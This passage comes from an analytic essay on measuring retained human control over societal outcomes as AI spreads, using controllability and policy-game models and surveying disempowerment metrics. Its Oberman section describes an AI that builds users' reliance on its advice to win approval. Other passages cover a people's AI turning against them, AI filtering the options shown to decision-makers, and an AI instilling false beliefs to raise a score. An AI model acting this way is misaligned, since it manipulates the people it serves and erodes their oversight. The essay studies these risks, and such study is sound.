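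Bouvier and Ornik first set aside enough of the controller's strength to cancel any unwanted input. A push z belongs to what remains if the controller can produce z − B_o u_o for every permitted unwanted input u_o. By a theorem of Otomar Hájek, the controller can bring the state to zero against every unwanted input exactly when the remaining pushes could do so if there were no unwanted input. Bouvier and Ornik then apply a rank test to the remaining pushes. They also require that no part of the system grows exponentially by itself, and that the remaining pushes can push in both directions on every real combination of variables that evolves independently of the others.

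They prove this for the whole state, but the same subtraction is useful for chosen outcomes. Take the shorter version of the training example, in which the budget directly affects both regions. Suppose the government can change the budget by up to 3 units and a southern wage subsidy by up to 1, while southern employers can use AI to raise or lower southern employment by up to 1. Starting from the baseline, employment after one period is

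North = b

South = b + s + o,

where b is the budget, s the subsidy and o the employers' push. The government's own levers have rank 2 for the two regions. But it may need the whole subsidy to cancel the employers' push, so it can guarantee only equal changes in both regions. The remaining pushes have rank 1, and the government has lost its control of the regional gap. If it could change the subsidy by up to 2 units, it could guarantee a gap of up to 1 in either direction.

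Opposition also causes delay. Bouvier and Ornik measure this by dividing the shortest time to reach a target when every actuator works by the shortest time under the worst opposition. Suppose an outcome keeps its full value from one period to the next, and people hold two levers that can move it by up to 3 units and 1 unit per period. They can move the outcome 12 units in three periods. If an opponent takes the smaller lever and pushes the other way, people can move the outcome only 2 units per period, so the same move takes six periods and the ratio is one half.

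Disturbance decoupling is an older approach, in which a feedback rule prevents other actors' pushes from ever reaching the outcomes. If people set their levers at u_h = Fx plus any further push they want, the rule works when

C(A + B_h F)^k B_o = 0 for every k.

Suppose firms in the original training example can change the number of training places, which would normally affect southern employment one period later. If the government sets the southern subsidy at −x1, it cancels that effect whatever the firms do. The government needs to see only the number of places, not the firms' decisions. *On the well-posedness in the solution of the disturbance decoupling* (2018) deals with the harder problem of finding such a rule when the controller sees only certain measurements.

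However, the condition doesn't limit how far the levers may have to move. If firms cut 100 training places, the government needs 100 units of subsidy to protect the South. The rule also doesn't stop northern employment from falling.

### Opponents with their own targets

The guaranteed range may seem too pessimistic, because firms and foreign governments rarely want the worst result for people. In policy games, they are players with their own targets. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only its own plan.

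Di Bartolomeo, Hughes Hallett and Acocella (2008), in *Policy Games, Policy Neutrality and Tinbergen Controllability under Rational Expectations*, use Tinbergen's rule to find out who wins. If two players share a target variable and each has as many independent levers as targets, no equilibrium exists unless they want the same value for that variable. In the contest y = u_h + u_o, suppose people want 1, firms want −1, and neither has a limit on how hard they can push. People push by 1, firms answer with −2, people raise their push to 3, firms answer with −4, and so on forever.

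Limits on how hard each side can push end this escalation. If people can push up to 3 and firms only up to 1, people get the outcome they want by pushing 2 against the firms' −1. If both can push up to 3, both end up at their limits and the outcome is 0.

Players who agree on a target can still miss it. If people and firms both want an outcome of 1, any two pushes that add up to 1 will achieve it. But if each side pushes by 1 without consulting the other, the outcome is 2. Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2011), in *The theory of economic policy*, describe this as a coordination failure, which can arise without conflict.

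Di Bartolomeo and colleagues also show that if only one player has enough levers for all its targets, the other players' policies have no effect on the targets they share with it. For example, suppose a central bank cares only about inflation, while the government has one lever and cares about both inflation and output. In any equilibrium, inflation settles at the bank's target, whatever the government wants. *Dynamic Controllability with Overlapping targets* (Di Bartolomeo, Acocella and Hughes Hallett, 2005) reaches a similar conclusion for games played over many periods.

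This result favours players who care about few outcomes. Citizens want jobs, clean air, safety and much else, so they have to spread their levers over all of these. An AI system that pursues only one of these outcomes could get its way on it, even though citizens' levers pass the rank test for that outcome.

The result changes if using a lever is costly. No player then has enough levers to satisfy all its aims, because keeping the cost down becomes an additional target. Suppose each player minimizes its squared distance from its target plus c times its squared push, with people still wanting 1 and firms −1:

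| | People's push | Firms' push | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 for both | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| AI cuts c to 0.1 for firms | 1.75 | −2.5 | −0.75 |

When the firms' costs fall, people push harder than before and still get a worse result. Their rank remains 1.

One could instead test whether people can control the outcomes after the others have responded. *Exact Controllability for Mean-Field Type Linear Game-Based Control Systems* (2023) does this for a regulator who oversees many agents. It first derives the agents' equilibrium responses, then analyzes whether the regulator can steer the system that includes them.

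In the present contest, if people commit to a push and firms then choose their best response, the outcome is

y = (c u_h − 1)/(1 + c),

where c is the firms' cost. When c is 1, people can reach their target of 1 by pushing 3 units, which is their limit. When c is 0.1, reaching it would take 21 units, and the best they can do with 3 is about −0.64. Yet the rank is 1 in both cases, because y still depends on u_h.

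### Four ways to lose control

People's guaranteed range can shrink because they lose levers, because the links from those levers to the outcomes weaken, because their opponents get stronger, or because someone else's advice shapes how they use their levers. In the contest where people can push up to 3 and the others up to 1, each of the following changes alone would shrink the range from 4 units wide to 1:

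| Change | Example | Guaranteed range |
|---|---|---|
| People lose levers | Their limit falls from 3 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Links weaken | Each unit they push moves the outcome by only 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Opponents get stronger | The others' limit rises from 1 to 2.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Advice shapes people's choices | A quarter of their push follows hostile advice | −0.5 to 0.5 |

In the last row, people control three-quarters of their push, or 2.25 units. They may need 0.75 units to cancel the effect of the advice and 1 unit to cancel the others' push, which leaves 0.5 units.

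The rank test misses all four changes. If the lever or the link were removed completely, the rank would fall to 0 and the test would detect it, but the test could never detect a stronger opponent.

The economy offers examples of the first three. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP and that labour receives around 60%. If AI replaces workers and nothing else replaces their wages, consumers will have a weaker lever because they will have less money to influence what firms produce. If a harmful industry can staff itself with AI, people can still refuse to work there, but their refusal will no longer be linked to the industry's output. Firms that grow rich from AI can also spend more on influencing policy, which makes them stronger opponents.

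The right remedy depends on which of these has happened. A right to strike protects one way for workers to influence outcomes, but it doesn't help if strikes no longer stop production. Limits on corporate lobbying reduce firms' influence without restoring any that citizens have lost.

### Advice that builds reliance

People may keep all their levers and still lose control if they increasingly use them as an AI system recommends. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models one person and one AI that can only give advice. In each round, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise acts on her own plan. Her reliance on the advice changes according to

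ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t)),

where η depends on how strongly the latest message builds reliance and δ is the rate at which reliance fades. Oberman's example is a driver who begins by checking a navigation system's directions. Because they are usually right, he stops checking, and a year later he could not find the route alone. He still wants to go to the same places.

In a linear model, we can treat ε as the share of people's push that follows advice. The term B_h u_h then splits into two parts:

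(1 − ε)B_h × (people's own choice) + εB_h × (the advice).

The second part should be counted among the other actors' levers. The first part has the same rank as B_h for any ε below 1, so people could follow advice in 99% of what they do and still pass the rank test.

An AI can have a reason to build people's reliance on it even if it does not want power. Oberman assumes that the AI's reward is the person's approval, and that people who rely on it more approve of the same answer more. In the paper's numerical example, a message that builds reliance is slightly less helpful, so it lowers approval by 0.1 now. If reliance starts at zero, the message raises approval by 0.01 in every later round. Each round counts for 95% as much as the one before.

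If the AI's memory is wiped after 15 rounds, which resets the person's reliance to zero, the message adds only about 0.097 to later approval, too little to make it worth sending. With a wipe after 16 rounds, it adds 0.102, which is enough. If there is no reset and reliance never fades, the AI keeps sending such messages for 64 rounds, by which time the person follows its advice 47% of the time.

To measure the loss, Oberman defines what a person can guarantee as the best result she can secure, at her present level of reliance, against the worst possible advice. The disempowerment index compares what she could have achieved alone at the start with what she can achieve now, given the advice she actually receives. It has three parts:

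index = displacement + channel loss − benevolence credit.

- Displacement is the fall in what she could achieve alone, because past advice has left her in a worse position.
- Channel loss is the difference between what she could achieve alone from her present position and what she can guarantee.
- The benevolence credit is the amount by which the actual advice leaves her better off than the worst advice would.

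Suppose a person gains 1 unit per round by doing a hard task, and she relies on advice 20% of the time. If the AI always tells her to avoid the task, she averages 0.8 units per round, and the index is 0.2 per round. If it always recommends what she would have done anyway, she gets 1 unit per round. The credit then cancels the channel loss and the index is zero, but she can still guarantee only 0.8 units.

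Oberman keeps the guarantee separate because the person could not fully resist if the AI stopped helping her. This follows the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never uses it. Nearly everyone depends on doctors, pilots and other experts in this way and benefits from it, which is a good reason to report both numbers. The index shows how well people are doing with the advice they get, while the guarantee shows how much they have at stake if that advice gets worse.

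The model also gives reasons to distrust some common safeguards. A check at deployment may find that people hardly rely on an AI, but the AI's later messages can increase their reliance. A permanent cap on ε limits the channel loss but not the displacement. In one of Oberman's examples, a single bad step leaves a person in a bad state forever. If an AI recommends this step every round and she follows its advice only 10% of the time, she still has an 88% chance of ending up there within 20 rounds. Short sessions can remove the incentive to build reliance, but they don't undo earlier damage.

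These results are theoretical and depend heavily on the link Oberman assumes between reliance and approval. The model leaves out changes in what people want, the loss of unused skills, and people who learn from advice and use it to form better plans of their own. It also covers only one person at a time, whereas in a society the officials who would enforce a cap on reliance may themselves rely on AI advice.

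### Evidence of AI in decisions

Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that individual people still guided most economic activity and had delegated a small share of economic choices to automated systems, such as those for product recommendations, trading and logistics. They thought AI might increasingly make decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers. Oberman cites M. Sharma and colleagues' 2026 analysis of real-world language model use as evidence that users measurably defer to the models.

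This evidence suggests that AI already takes part in economic and personal decisions, but not that people have lost control of the results. A trading program that follows a pension fund's instructions is one of the fund's tools, however many trades it makes. Deferring to good advice can also help people get what they want. To estimate the guaranteed range, researchers would need to know how far AI systems could move an outcome against people's wishes and how quickly people could notice and respond. Counts of automated decisions, or of conversations in which people defer to AI, don't measure either.

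### AI as people's lever

AI can also help people control outcomes. If an AI system adds 2 units to people's limit of 3 while other actors can still push only 1, the guaranteed range grows from [−2, 2] to [−4, 4]. AI might also detect other actors' pushes early enough for people to see them before acting, and people could then secure exact values instead of a band.

AI systems can help people without being under their command. Acocella and colleagues describe implicit coalitions, in which players who want the same values for their shared targets can act as one if together they have enough levers. The coalition lasts only as long as they agree. In the training example, if a large AI-run employer in the South wants the same employment levels as the government, its hiring can supply the second independent push that the national budget lacks.

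Whether people gain overall depends on how everyone else's limits change. If the others also get an AI that adds 2 units to their limit, people's range returns to −2 to 2. The contest would then be 5 against 3 instead of 3 against 1, with both sides putting in more effort for the same result.

The greater danger is that people's own AI might stop serving them, because its developer changes it, an attacker takes it over, or its aims turn out to differ from theirs. If its 2 units go to the other side, people can push 3 units against the others' 3, so the only value they can guarantee is 0. This is the same problem as the misfiring thrusters, which the station was also supposed to control.

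A cautious test would therefore calculate people's guaranteed range twice, first with the AI's column in B_h and then with it in B_o. People can avoid the second result if they can reliably switch the AI off. They then have 3 units against 1 again, provided their own levers still work. If years of relying on the AI have reduced their own limit from 3 units to 1, switching it off leaves them with a guaranteed range of 0.

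## Turning the test into a measure of retained human control

People can pass the rank test for an outcome and still be able to guarantee at most one value of it, so a measure of retained human control has to include more than a rank. Nobody appears to have published such a measure for a society. The one below is built from the theory, and its numbers come from the invented country with the training budget.

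Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Node Contributions and the Limits of Static Controllability*, come closest. They take models estimated from political, economic, financial and environmental data and score each variable by how strongly a disturbance to it spreads through the system over a fixed time. The scores don't show which variables people control, or whether people can use them to steer the outcomes they care about.

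### Building the measure

An analyst could build the measure in five steps:

1. Choose the outcomes, the size of one unit of each, and a deadline for reaching targets.
2. List the levers that people hold and the limits on each. List the levers of firms, foreign states and independent AI systems separately.
3. Estimate the matrices A and B from data on how the outcomes responded when someone moved a lever.
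4. Calculate the four figures in the table below.
5. Repeat the calculation every year with the same outcomes, units and deadline.

| Figure | Calculation for p outcomes | A loss it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable share | Rank of [CB, CAB, ..., CA^(n−1)B], divided by p | No lever can move some combination of outcomes any more |
| Holdable share | Rank of C(I − A)^(−1)B, divided by p | People can hold fewer outcomes at levels of their choice |
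| Effort | For each outcome, 1 divided by its diagonal entry in CWC^T | A lever has become weaker |
| Guaranteed range | The values left after people cancel the others' strongest pushes | An opponent has become stronger |

Suppose the government in the original training example can also use the southern wage subsidy, and cares about average employment, the regional gap and northern tax revenue. It can change the training budget by up to 3 units per period and the subsidy by up to 2. Southern employers can raise or lower southern employment by up to 1 unit per period, and the government sees what they did before it acts. The country starts at the baseline, and the deadline is four periods away.

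The two levers can move the three outcomes in three independent directions, so the reachable share is 3/3. Holding the outcomes is harder. A constant budget u and a constant subsidy v eventually produce

average = 4u + v, gap = −2v, revenue = 8u.

Revenue therefore always settles at twice the average plus the gap. The government can choose any two of the three levels, but those two fix the third, so the holdable share is 2/3.

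Then southern employers replace the subsidised workers with AI systems, and the subsidy stops working. The next annual report looks like this:

| | With the subsidy | After the subsidy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable share | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| Holdable share | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Effort to raise the average by 1 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Effort to open a gap of 1 | 0.75 | Impossible |
| Effort to raise revenue by 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
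| Guaranteed range, average | −9.19 to 9.19 | Within 0.5 of any target from −7.81 to 7.81 |
| Guaranteed range, gap | −1.88 to 1.88 | None |
| Guaranteed range, revenue | −7.5 to 7.5 | −7.5 to 7.5 |

Each effort and range applies to one outcome and lets the other two end up anywhere. After the subsidy fails, the employers alone decide where the gap ends up within the range from −1.88 to 1.88. The government also controls the average less exactly, because the training budget acts too slowly to correct whatever the employers do in the last period.

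### Estimation errors

With real data, an exact rank would be almost useless. Suppose the statistics office estimates that the South keeps 0.51 of its employment each period when the true share is 0.50. After the subsidy fails, the estimated model still gives a reachable share of 3/3, which hides the loss. But in that model, opening a gap of 1 takes an effort of about 3,000. The analyst should therefore set a maximum effort in advance, say 100 for a move of one unit, and count only the directions that take less effort than that. The reachable share then falls to 2/3, as it should. The holdable share falls to 1/3 even without such a limit, because a single working lever can hold only one direction.

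A maximum effort makes the choice of units matter more. Kuskova and colleagues found their own scores similarly sensitive, since rescaling the variables could raise one variable's share of the total from a small minority to a large majority.

Fitting a new linear model every year works if society changes gradually. In simulations, Kuskova and colleagues found that when relationships were stable or drifted smoothly, scores from a fixed linear model agreed with scores that followed the changing system. The two disagreed when the system switched between lasting regimes, and most of all when an effect reversed direction. For example, a wage subsidy might raise employment in some months but lower it by the same amount in months when firms spend the money on AI systems. If both kinds of month were equally common, a model fitted to the whole year would find no effect, even if the subsidy had a strong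 effect every month.

### Why one combined number misleads

Suppose the subsidy keeps working, but northern tax revenue comes to depend on the profits of AI firms, so the government can no longer affect it. The reachable share falls to 2/3, as it did when the subsidy failed, so it can't show which loss has happened. The holdable share doesn't even show that there has been a loss. It stays at 2/3 because the levels of the other two outcomes already fixed the level of revenue.

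Listing the outcomes that the government can still steer individually isn't enough either. If it lost the training budget and kept the subsidy, it could still steer average employment or the gap on its own. But every unit it added to the average would shift the gap by 2 in the South's favour, so the reachable share would be only 1/3. A useful report needs to give both the reachable shares and the combinations of outcomes that the levers cannot reach.

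Oberman gives a more general reason to avoid a single score. One position clearly gives a person at least as much power as another if it lets her bring about every future that the other does. But a rich person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can travel each have options the other lacks, so ranking them requires a further judgement about which options matter. Comparing a country that has lost control of its regional gap with one that has lost control of its revenue requires the same kind of judgement.

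The best argument for a single number is that it gets people's attention. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose an index of how power is shifting between groups such as technology companies and civil society. They argue that indices like the Human Development Index have changed policy by making a complicated subject easy to compare and discuss. But they also list measuring power as a single number among the common mistakes, along with reducing power to resources such as money. An annual report on control could instead get attention by first naming the outcome people have lost control over.

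### Counting what AI does

Most existing proposals start from AI's share of activity. Kulveit and colleagues suggest economic indicators that include AI's share of national output and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. For culture, they suggest tracking how much widely consumed content AI produces, and for the state, AI's role in legal processes and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, collects indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society.

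Statistics offices could collect many of these figures without a model of how society works, which is a large advantage. The main objection is that people can use AI without losing power to it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online forum post, points out that people who use AI to write all their code may be getting exactly what they want.

The candidate measure can distinguish a rise in AI's share of the work from a loss of government control. Suppose the agency that runs the training programme hands all its work to AI systems, and each unit of the budget then pays for two training places instead of one. AI's share of the agency's work has risen to 100%, but the government's control has grown, because the effort needed to raise revenue by 1 falls from 0.31 to 0.08. AI's share of work also rose when the southern employers replaced their subsidised workers, but in that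 case the government lost control of the gap.

This answer to the objection works only if the AI systems keep doing what the government asks. Data from years in which they followed instructions can't show whether they would carry out an order to close the programme. The analyst should therefore also calculate the guaranteed range counting the agency's AI among the opponents. To check more directly whether officials merely rubber-stamp AI decisions, the forum post suggests sending them cases they ought to reject and counting how many they catch. According to a reply to the post, such tests mainly cover predictable errors. They can miss officials who notice a problem but stay silent for fear of liability, or who respond too slowly.

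*Who's in Charge?* (2026) also examines what happens in conversations with AI assistants, not just how much people use them. Some users appeared to follow AI-written scripts word for word when making personal decisions that depended on their values. In user feedback data, conversations with the potential to disempower users became more common over time, though the reasons are uncertain. These findings are better evidence of lost control than a count of conversations, but they concern individuals. A society whose members defer to AI in private life might still be able to set its budgets and laws.

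Even a real loss of control may be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. An annual report should therefore state what it would take to recover each lost lever. If southern employers could rehire people within a year, the country would be in a much better position than if nobody remembered how to do the jobs.

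### Counting who decides

The reachable share is the same whether five elected people or five AI systems set the training budget. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, focuses on who makes the decision. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and whether people or AI systems belong to them.

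Take a committee of five that decides by majority vote. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten of these:

| Committee | Only people | Mixed | Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AI systems | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AI systems | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With two AI members, people can still decide everything, but only if all three of them agree. With three AI members, people can't win any vote without an AI system's support. The minimal coalitions have three members in every case, so on this committee the loss of human control shows only in who belongs to them.

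Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways this kind of control could erode. People may lose their seats, AI systems may gain seats, or AI systems may shape which options reach the people who vote. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls the last of these the most subtle, because people wouldn't know about the options they never saw. A five-person committee choosing between two plans written by an AI system still has ten human coalitions. To detect the problem, someone would have to find out which plans the AI left out.

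The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux want to monitor how close a society is to this state, which they see as the point of no return. A human dictator also fits this description, so the end state shows only that power is concentrated. Determining whether AI holds that power requires knowing who is in the coalition.

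Boudreaux suggests tracking three practical warning signs: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because they also fall when the AI's advice improves. He says he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

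Coalitions show who makes a decision, but not whether the decision has any effect. If a committee of five sets the wage subsidy, its coalitions stay the same even when the subsidy no longer has any effect.

### Counting the goals people can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure power one person at a time. Their metric is meant as an objective for AI systems, which would act to increase it, but it could also serve as a yardstick. For every goal a person might have, let c be the probability that she attains it, reduced if she has to wait. With the settings Heitzig and Potham favour, her power in bits is

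I = log₂(sum of c² over all possible goals).

Someone who can choose with certainty between four goals has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If she could attain each goal only half the time, the squared probabilities would sum to 4 × 0.5² = 1, and she would have log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Because the probabilities are squared, reliable options can count for more than a larger number of doubtful ones.

An older metric, which A. Klyubin and colleagues called empowerment in 2005, measures how much information a person's actions can transmit to the state of the world, regardless of her goals. This is roughly how many results she can produce that an observer could tell apart. The two metrics agree if each action has its own certain result and she knows which is which, but differ when she doesn't know or makes mistakes. In a thought experiment from the forum post on measuring disempowerment, an AI gives someone a remote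 control to the universe without explaining the buttons. If there are 1,024 buttons with different effects, her empowerment is 10 bits. But a button pressed at random has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving her the result she wants, so her power on Heitzig and Potham's metric is close to zero.

To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives most weight to those with the least power. In its simplest version, it is

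P = −log₂(sum of 2^(−I) over all people).

If two people have 3 bits each, P is 2. If one has 6 bits and the other none, P is about −0.02, although the total is the same. With this version, if two people start with one bit of choice each and the first loses hers, nothing the second gains can make up for it.

This is a better way to represent a population than adding up everyone's levers, but it requires a model of how the world works, a model of how people would behave for each goal they might have, and a list of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham analyse only stylised situations, and leave methods for larger models and tests with real people to later work. The metric also treats all goals alike, so someone who loses the option of a job but gains two equally reliable choices of television channel scores higher than before. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an AI system trying to raise the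 score might give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them attain more goals.

### Setting goals as well as reaching them

All these metrics take some list of outcomes, choices or goals as given. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, include the choice of goals in control itself. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. This requires four things:

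- People can set goals and change them later.
- They have a working control loop, so they can sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene.
- They have enough means to deal with whatever gets in the way, which Chin and colleagues call requisite variety.
- The parts of the system they rely on have goals that fit their own.

The candidate measure covers the power to intervene, and the guaranteed range is one way to quantify requisite variety. The measure's largest omission is who sets the goals, so a population that let an AI system write its list of outcomes could still score 3/3 every year.

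Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. The failed subsidy is an example, because the government loses its means of control whether or not anyone else can steer the gap. Chin and colleagues exclude foregone conclusions, and a target that employment would reach anyway takes no effort. This is a good reason to measure the effort needed to move employment one unit away from where it would otherwise go.

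Their framework supplies conditions to check instead of a common scale, so two assessors could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a country had lost much control. Each proposal has a different gap:

| Proposal | What it measures | Inputs | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate measure | How far people's levers can move chosen outcomes | Outcomes, levers, limits and an estimated model | Who chose the outcomes and who holds the levers |
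| Sector indicators | How much AI does | Statistics on output, content and decisions | Whether AI's work serves people |
| Moon and Boudreaux | Which groups can settle a decision | Members, voting rules and options | Whether the decision has any effect |
| Heitzig and Potham | How many goals each person can reliably attain | Models of the world and of behaviour, and possible goals | Which goals matter most |
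| Empowerment | How many distinct results a person's actions can produce | A model of the world | Whether she knows how to get what she wants |
| Chin and colleagues | Whether people can set and achieve goals | Judgements about four conditions | How much control people have lost |

### Unused levers and divided people

The candidate measure describes what people could do with their levers, even if they never use them. Kim and colleagues instead restrict their index to power that someone exercises over others. Ability seems better to measure, since a right to strike can restrain an employer without anyone striking. But it is hard to estimate the effect of a lever that nobody uses. If a union last went on strike twenty years ago, the data from that strike can't show how much automation has since reduced the effect a strike would have.

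Ability on paper also assumes that people know what their levers do, so a government that didn't know would still score 3/3. The candidate measure shares this flaw with empowerment in the remote control example. An analyst could correct for it by asking real officials to steer a simulation of the country towards given targets and counting only the outcomes they reach.

Treating people as one actor is a more serious weakness. Suppose the national government holds the training budget and an elected southern council holds the wage subsidy. Together they have a reachable share of 3/3, but alone the government has 2/3 and the council 1/3. If they disagree about the gap, the council can use its subsidy against the government, which then can't guarantee any value of the gap. The combined score doesn't show this conflict, and it would also be 3/3 if a dictator held both levers.

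The analyst could fix this by calculating the figures for each group that holds levers, then finding the smallest set of groups whose combined levers reach every outcome. This would bring the measure closer to Moon and Boudreaux's minimal coalitions. In the example, the smallest set contains both the government and the council, whereas under a dictator it contains one person. Twenty groups can form more than a million combinations, so the analyst would have to choose a few that matter politically.

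### Gaming the list of outcomes

A government could also raise its score by dropping an outcome that it can't control. After the subsidy fails, removing the gap from the list raises the holdable share from 1/3 to 1/2. Kim and colleagues follow a handbook on composite indices whose ten steps include sensitivity analysis. Here, the analysis could recalculate the score with each outcome left out in turn. Leaving out the gap gives a reachable share of 100%, while leaving out either of the others gives 50%. This wide spread would show that the score depends heavily on which outcomes are listed.

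An independent body could fix the list for several years. It should also fix the deadline, the maximum effort and the assumed limits on every lever, because a government could manipulate these just as easily.

### A first trial

Job training and wage subsidies would be a reasonable sector for a first trial. The sector has only a few public levers, many countries publish monthly employment figures, and employers differ in how much AI they use. Researchers could begin by checking whether the method detects a known past loss of control, such as when countries adopted the euro and gave up setting their own interest rates. If the method missed a change that large, it would be unlikely to detect a subsidy gradually losing its effect.

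The test also needs reliable data on what the levers do. Governments tend to spend more on training when jobs are disappearing, so a simple comparison could make training look harmful. To avoid this, officials could choose at random which districts get extra training places first. Suppose an extra unit of training raises a district's monthly employment by 1, while other influences make employment vary with a standard deviation of 2. Tracking 85 districts would give about 1,000 monthly observations a year. If half the districts got the extra unit each month and the observations were independent, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the effect from 1 to 0.5 between one year and the next. Employment is correlated from month to month, so a real trial would need more districts or more time.

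The limits on how hard other actors can push would be the hardest input to obtain. Past disputes show how quickly employers have changed their hiring, but they are little guide to what the same employers could do with better AI, so the researchers would have to publish the guaranteed range under several assumed limits. They would also need to interview officials and employers to find out who really makes each decision, and use test cases to check whether officials would notice a bad recommendation.

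Before the trial, the researchers should commit to a standard for success. The model should predict how employment responds to next year's policy changes better than a forecast that leaves out the levers, and it should distinguish districts where AI made the training programme more effective from those where employers used AI to stop hiring. If a simple survey of employers' AI use predicted the loss of control just as well, the survey would be the better measure because it would cost far less to repeat every year.
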